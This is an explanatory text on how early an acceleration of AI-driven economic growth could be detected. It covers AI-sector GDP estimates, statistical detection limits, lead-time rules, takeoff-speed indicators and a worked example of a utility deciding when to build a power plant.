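The closest real counterpart to the doubling sector is the US "AI GDP" that Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate in *Measuring the AI Economy*. They treat data centres and AI labs as an island that imports electricity and labour and exports AI services. The island's GDP more than doubled each year, from $42 billion in 2023 to $102 billion in 2024 and $251 billion in 2025. The 2025 figure is about 0.8 percent of the US economy, close to the sector's share in year three of the example.

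That resemblance is a reason to watch the sector closely, but it doesn't show that US growth will reach 30 percent six years later. More than two fifths of the 2025 figure is computing used to develop AI, which companies count as investment and can cut if revenue disappoints. The estimate also assumes that AI companies split their computing evenly between developing AI and serving customers. Hanson notes that most fast-growing sectors slow down because the size of the whole economy limits them. As an early sign of industrial growth, he suggests the number of scientific journals, which has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy took around a century to double. People at the time could have noticed the journals, but would have had no obvious reason to single them out from everything else that was growing quickly.

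Fast growth can also barely show up in GDP when prices collapse, as happened with computer chips. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the price of AI services of a given quality falls by about 94 percent a year. They expect this to change if AI becomes a close substitute for workers, because customers would then compare its price with wages instead of with last year's AI. Prices might then fall more slowly, and growth that had hardly shown in GDP could appear there abruptly. If AI use rises while prices stay stable, instead of falling as chip prices did, that would be a much stronger sign that AI is becoming a close substitute for workers.

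Official statistics do not yet track AI as a single sector, and improving them takes a long time. According to Korinek and McKelvey, decades passed between the first proposals to count research spending as investment and statisticians doing so. Better AI statistics are therefore one of the responses that take longer to prepare than the warning of faster growth would allow, and starting on them now would cost little.

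### The cube law of detection

In their October 2026 paper, Li and colleagues show how soon anyone could distinguish steady from accelerating progress in AI research under the best possible conditions. Under their first hypothesis, improvements in AI software arrive at random but at a constant average rate. Under the second, each improvement raises the rate by the same percentage, so the waits between improvements tend to get shorter. An observer records the first n waiting times, then must choose between the hypotheses.

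Let ℓ be the amount by which each improvement raises the logarithm of the rate. After k improvements, the rates under the two hypotheses differ by kℓ in logarithms. While that gap is small, the next waiting time provides evidence of about (kℓ)²/2. Early waits say almost nothing, because the two hypotheses still predict nearly the same thing, and each later wait is more informative than the last. Adding them up gives

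total evidence ≈ (ℓ²/2) × (1² + 2² + … + n²) ≈ ℓ²n³ / 6

Doubling the number of observations therefore gives about eight times as much evidence. The slope test for GDP growth has the same property, because the square of the slope's standard error shrinks with the cube of the number of observations. Ten years of growth figures are therefore almost useless for finding a trend, while forty are nearly conclusive.

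For their numerical example, Li and colleagues use a returns ratio r of 1.39 and software that initially doubles in efficiency every 4.5 months. To keep the chance of either mistake at or below 5 percent, the observer needs:

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Expected time until the decision | Expected time left before the blow-up | Share of the original expected time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
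| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months | 60% |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months | 33% |
| 100% (a doubling) | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months | 9% |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months | 1% |

*The counts are exact. The approximate formula in the section on curve fitting gave 29 for improvements of 10 percent.*

If progress comes in doublings, the observer needs nine of them to decide. By then, research is running more than eleven times as fast as at the start, and only about 9 percent of the originally expected time remains. If progress comes in many small steps, the observer can decide while most of the time is still left. Monitoring small improvements inside AI companies would therefore give much more warning than waiting for new model releases.

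A real observer would have less information and do worse. Li and colleagues expect that someone who did not know the initial rate would need about 1.6 times as many improvements, though they have not proved it. No fixed number of observations is enough to reliably detect an acceleration that may be arbitrarily slow. An agency that repeated the test after each improvement would also raise more false alarms unless it adjusted the threshold.

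All of this describes AI progress under ideal observation, and not GDP, which might accelerate years later or not at all.

### The lead-time rule

The same model gives a rule for when to start a response. Each improvement speeds up everything after it by the same factor, so the rest of the process always looks like a scaled copy of the whole. If progress comes in doublings and the current expected doubling time is m, the time left averages 4.2m, with a 5 percent chance of less than 2.15m and a 5 percent chance of more than 7.1m.

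A response with lead time L will therefore be ready in time with 95 percent probability only if

m ≥ L / 2.15

For a twelve-month response, m must be at least 5.6 months. The example starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so the deadline has passed before the observer sees the first doubling. A response that begins on the first day still has an 86 percent chance of being ready, which is less than 95 percent.

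Combined with the detection result, this rule implies that waiting for proof leaves little time to respond. After nine doublings, the expected doubling time has fallen to about 12 days. Only a response that takes less than four weeks then has a 95 percent chance of being ready, so anyone who needs a year has to act on much weaker evidence.

Li and colleagues conclude that a plan based on their model should depend on the current doubling time rather than a calendar date. For example, a company could commit to starting a year-long security upgrade when its software's doubling time falls to eight months. This threshold leaves some margin for measurement error, which the rule itself does not account for.

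### Choosing indicators and triggers

Commitments like this need a trigger, which is a measurement and a threshold that the planner sets in advance. The best-known measure of how abruptly AI might transform the economy is Christiano's doubling test from 2018. Under this test, a takeoff is "slow" if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. An eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year doubling, and so on.

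Historically, world output has usually doubled over 4n years before it first doubled over n years. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) found one clear exception, between 4000 and 3000 BCE, and a probable one between 10,000 and 4000 BCE, around the beginning of farming. The Industrial Revolution was not an exception. However, the output figures for both exceptions are little more than guesses.

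The test was designed to classify accelerations and is poorly suited to warning of them. In the slowly accelerating economy, the first four-year doubling ends in year 57, about six years before the first one-year doubling begins. But growth has already reached 21 percent a year by year 57, and the slope test would probably have revealed the trend two decades earlier. In the economy with the doubling sector, the first four-year doubling ends in year ten, after growth has passed 30 percent.

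Gradual progress in AI can even fail the test. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else, and argues that AI may hardly affect GDP until it is almost transformative. The doubling-sector example shows this, even though the sector grows at a constant rate. The economy's first two-year doubling begins early in year nine, when output has grown by only about 73 percent over the previous eight years, so there has been no eight-year doubling. If the sector quadrupled every year, also a constant rate, the economy would fail the four-year version too.

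Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the AI Impacts comparison, raises a more basic objection to using GDP in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. Kokotajlo argues that faster growth is a late effect of AI, and that people could lose the ability to prevent a disaster before growth speeds up. An AI system that costs a million dollars a day might be too expensive to replace ordinary workers but cheap enough to guide a political faction. Europeans had likewise conquered most of the Americas by 1700, when world output still seemed to be following its earlier trend.

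Christiano replied that the change was visible by 1700 to anyone looking in the right place. Britain's population grew by 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39 percent between 1500 and 1700, while world population growth rose only from 0.09 to 0.18 percent. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better guide than world output, and that the Industrial Revolution supports the objection less than the essay had claimed. The objection still holds for risks that do not depend on the size of the economy, and a trigger for those risks would have to measure what AI systems can do.

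Measurements of AI ability respond quickly but are noisy. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests of AI systems into one scale and tries to detect accelerations in simulated data. In one simulation, its method took about three months to detect that the pace of progress had doubled. Detection took about four times as long when the noise rose from half the baseline level to four times that level, and false alarms were fairly common. The method is therefore better suited to deciding when to investigate than when to start an expensive programme.

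Economic indicators can confirm or contradict such an alarm. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows twelve of them, including output, productivity, interest rates, electricity generation and capital's share of income. For each, it uses data up to 2019 to simulate the range expected without a transformation. A reading above the 80th percentile counts as mild evidence of transformation and one above the 95th as strong. On 1 July 2026, six indicators were neutral, four showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence, and the lab saw no decisive evidence of transformation.

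Six of the twelve indicators were mild or strong, when two or three would be expected by chance if nothing had changed. But several indicators measure related things, and the method deliberately counts the continuation of trends from before 2019 as evidence. Both strong readings, for capital's share of income and for software and research as a share of business assets, continue such trends. The three growth indicators, for output, total factor productivity and labour productivity, were all neutral.

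Early warnings that growth is accelerating are often wrong, and reliable ones come late, so it makes sense to take cheap steps in response to early warnings and save expensive steps for reliable ones.

### A power plant under three growth paths

Suppose a regional electricity company has 30 percent more capacity than it needs, and demand rises in step with economic output. A new plant costs $4 billion and runs for forty years. The company needs three years and $200 million to buy land, obtain permits and arrange a grid connection, then four years and $3.8 billion to build the plant. It pays 5 percent interest after inflation. These are round numbers for illustration.

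If growth stagnates at 0.5 percent, present capacity is enough for 53 years, longer than a plant begun today would last. At a steady 2 percent, it is enough for 13 years. In the doubling-sector example, demand exceeds capacity early in year seven. After that, each year without the new plant costs the region, say, $1 billion in shortages.

The company could do nothing until rising demand or the sector data in year three force it to act. On the explosive path, the plant would then open in year ten, three years late. A second option is to prepare the site now and begin construction if the sector data sound the alarm, which would have the plant open in year seven. It could also commit to the whole plant today. Compared with waiting, the gains and losses in today's money are roughly:

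| | Stagnation | Steady growth | Explosive growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare the site now | −$0.2 billion | −$0.05 billion | +$1.5 billion |
| Commit to the whole plant now | −$3.5 billion | −$0.9 billion | +$1.5 billion |

If the acceleration never comes, preparing the site costs at most the $200 million. Under steady growth it costs only about $50 million in interest, because the company would have spent the money six years later anyway. Committing to the whole plant is no better than preparing the site if the alarm works, and far worse if growth is slow.

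Preparing the site pays off if the chance of explosive growth is above about 3 percent, assuming the economy would otherwise grow steadily. If it would otherwise stagnate, the threshold is about 12 percent. These thresholds leave out the cost of false alarms. They also depend on the figure of $1 billion a year, which could be much too low in a booming economy, and on an interest rate that explosive growth would raise.

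The company still needs a probability to compare with them. In the same exchange with Garfinkel, Christiano suggested giving acceleration a significant chance during each doubling of output, while allowing for the recent slowdown. At 2 percent growth, output doubles in about 35 years, so if the chance is 20 percent per doubling, it is about 6 percent over the next ten years. Only some of those accelerations would be as sudden as the one in the example. Whether to prepare the site is then a close call, and it depends mainly on how likely the company thinks stagnation is.

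Construction requires much better evidence. If the alarm sounds in year three, the company can build at once or wait until the acceleration is confirmed in GDP data at the end of year six. On the explosive path, waiting would delay the opening from year seven to year eleven. If the alarm is false and steady growth continues, building at once would waste almost $1 billion in interest. The company should therefore build at once only if it thinks the alarm has more than about a 30 percent chance of being real, or more than 60 percent if the alternative is stagnation.

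The same approach works for a pension system financed by taxes on wages. Korinek and McKelvey warn that a finance ministry using conventional data for its ten-year revenue forecasts will underestimate the risk that AI erodes this tax base. Parliament could pass a law now that moves part of the cost to a broader tax if labour's share of income stays below a set threshold for three years. The slowest work, writing and debating the law, would already be done. Under steady growth or stagnation, pensions and taxes would stay the same as long as labour's share stayed above the threshold. But the threshold would have to be well below the present share, which is already at a record low for reasons that mostly predate AI.
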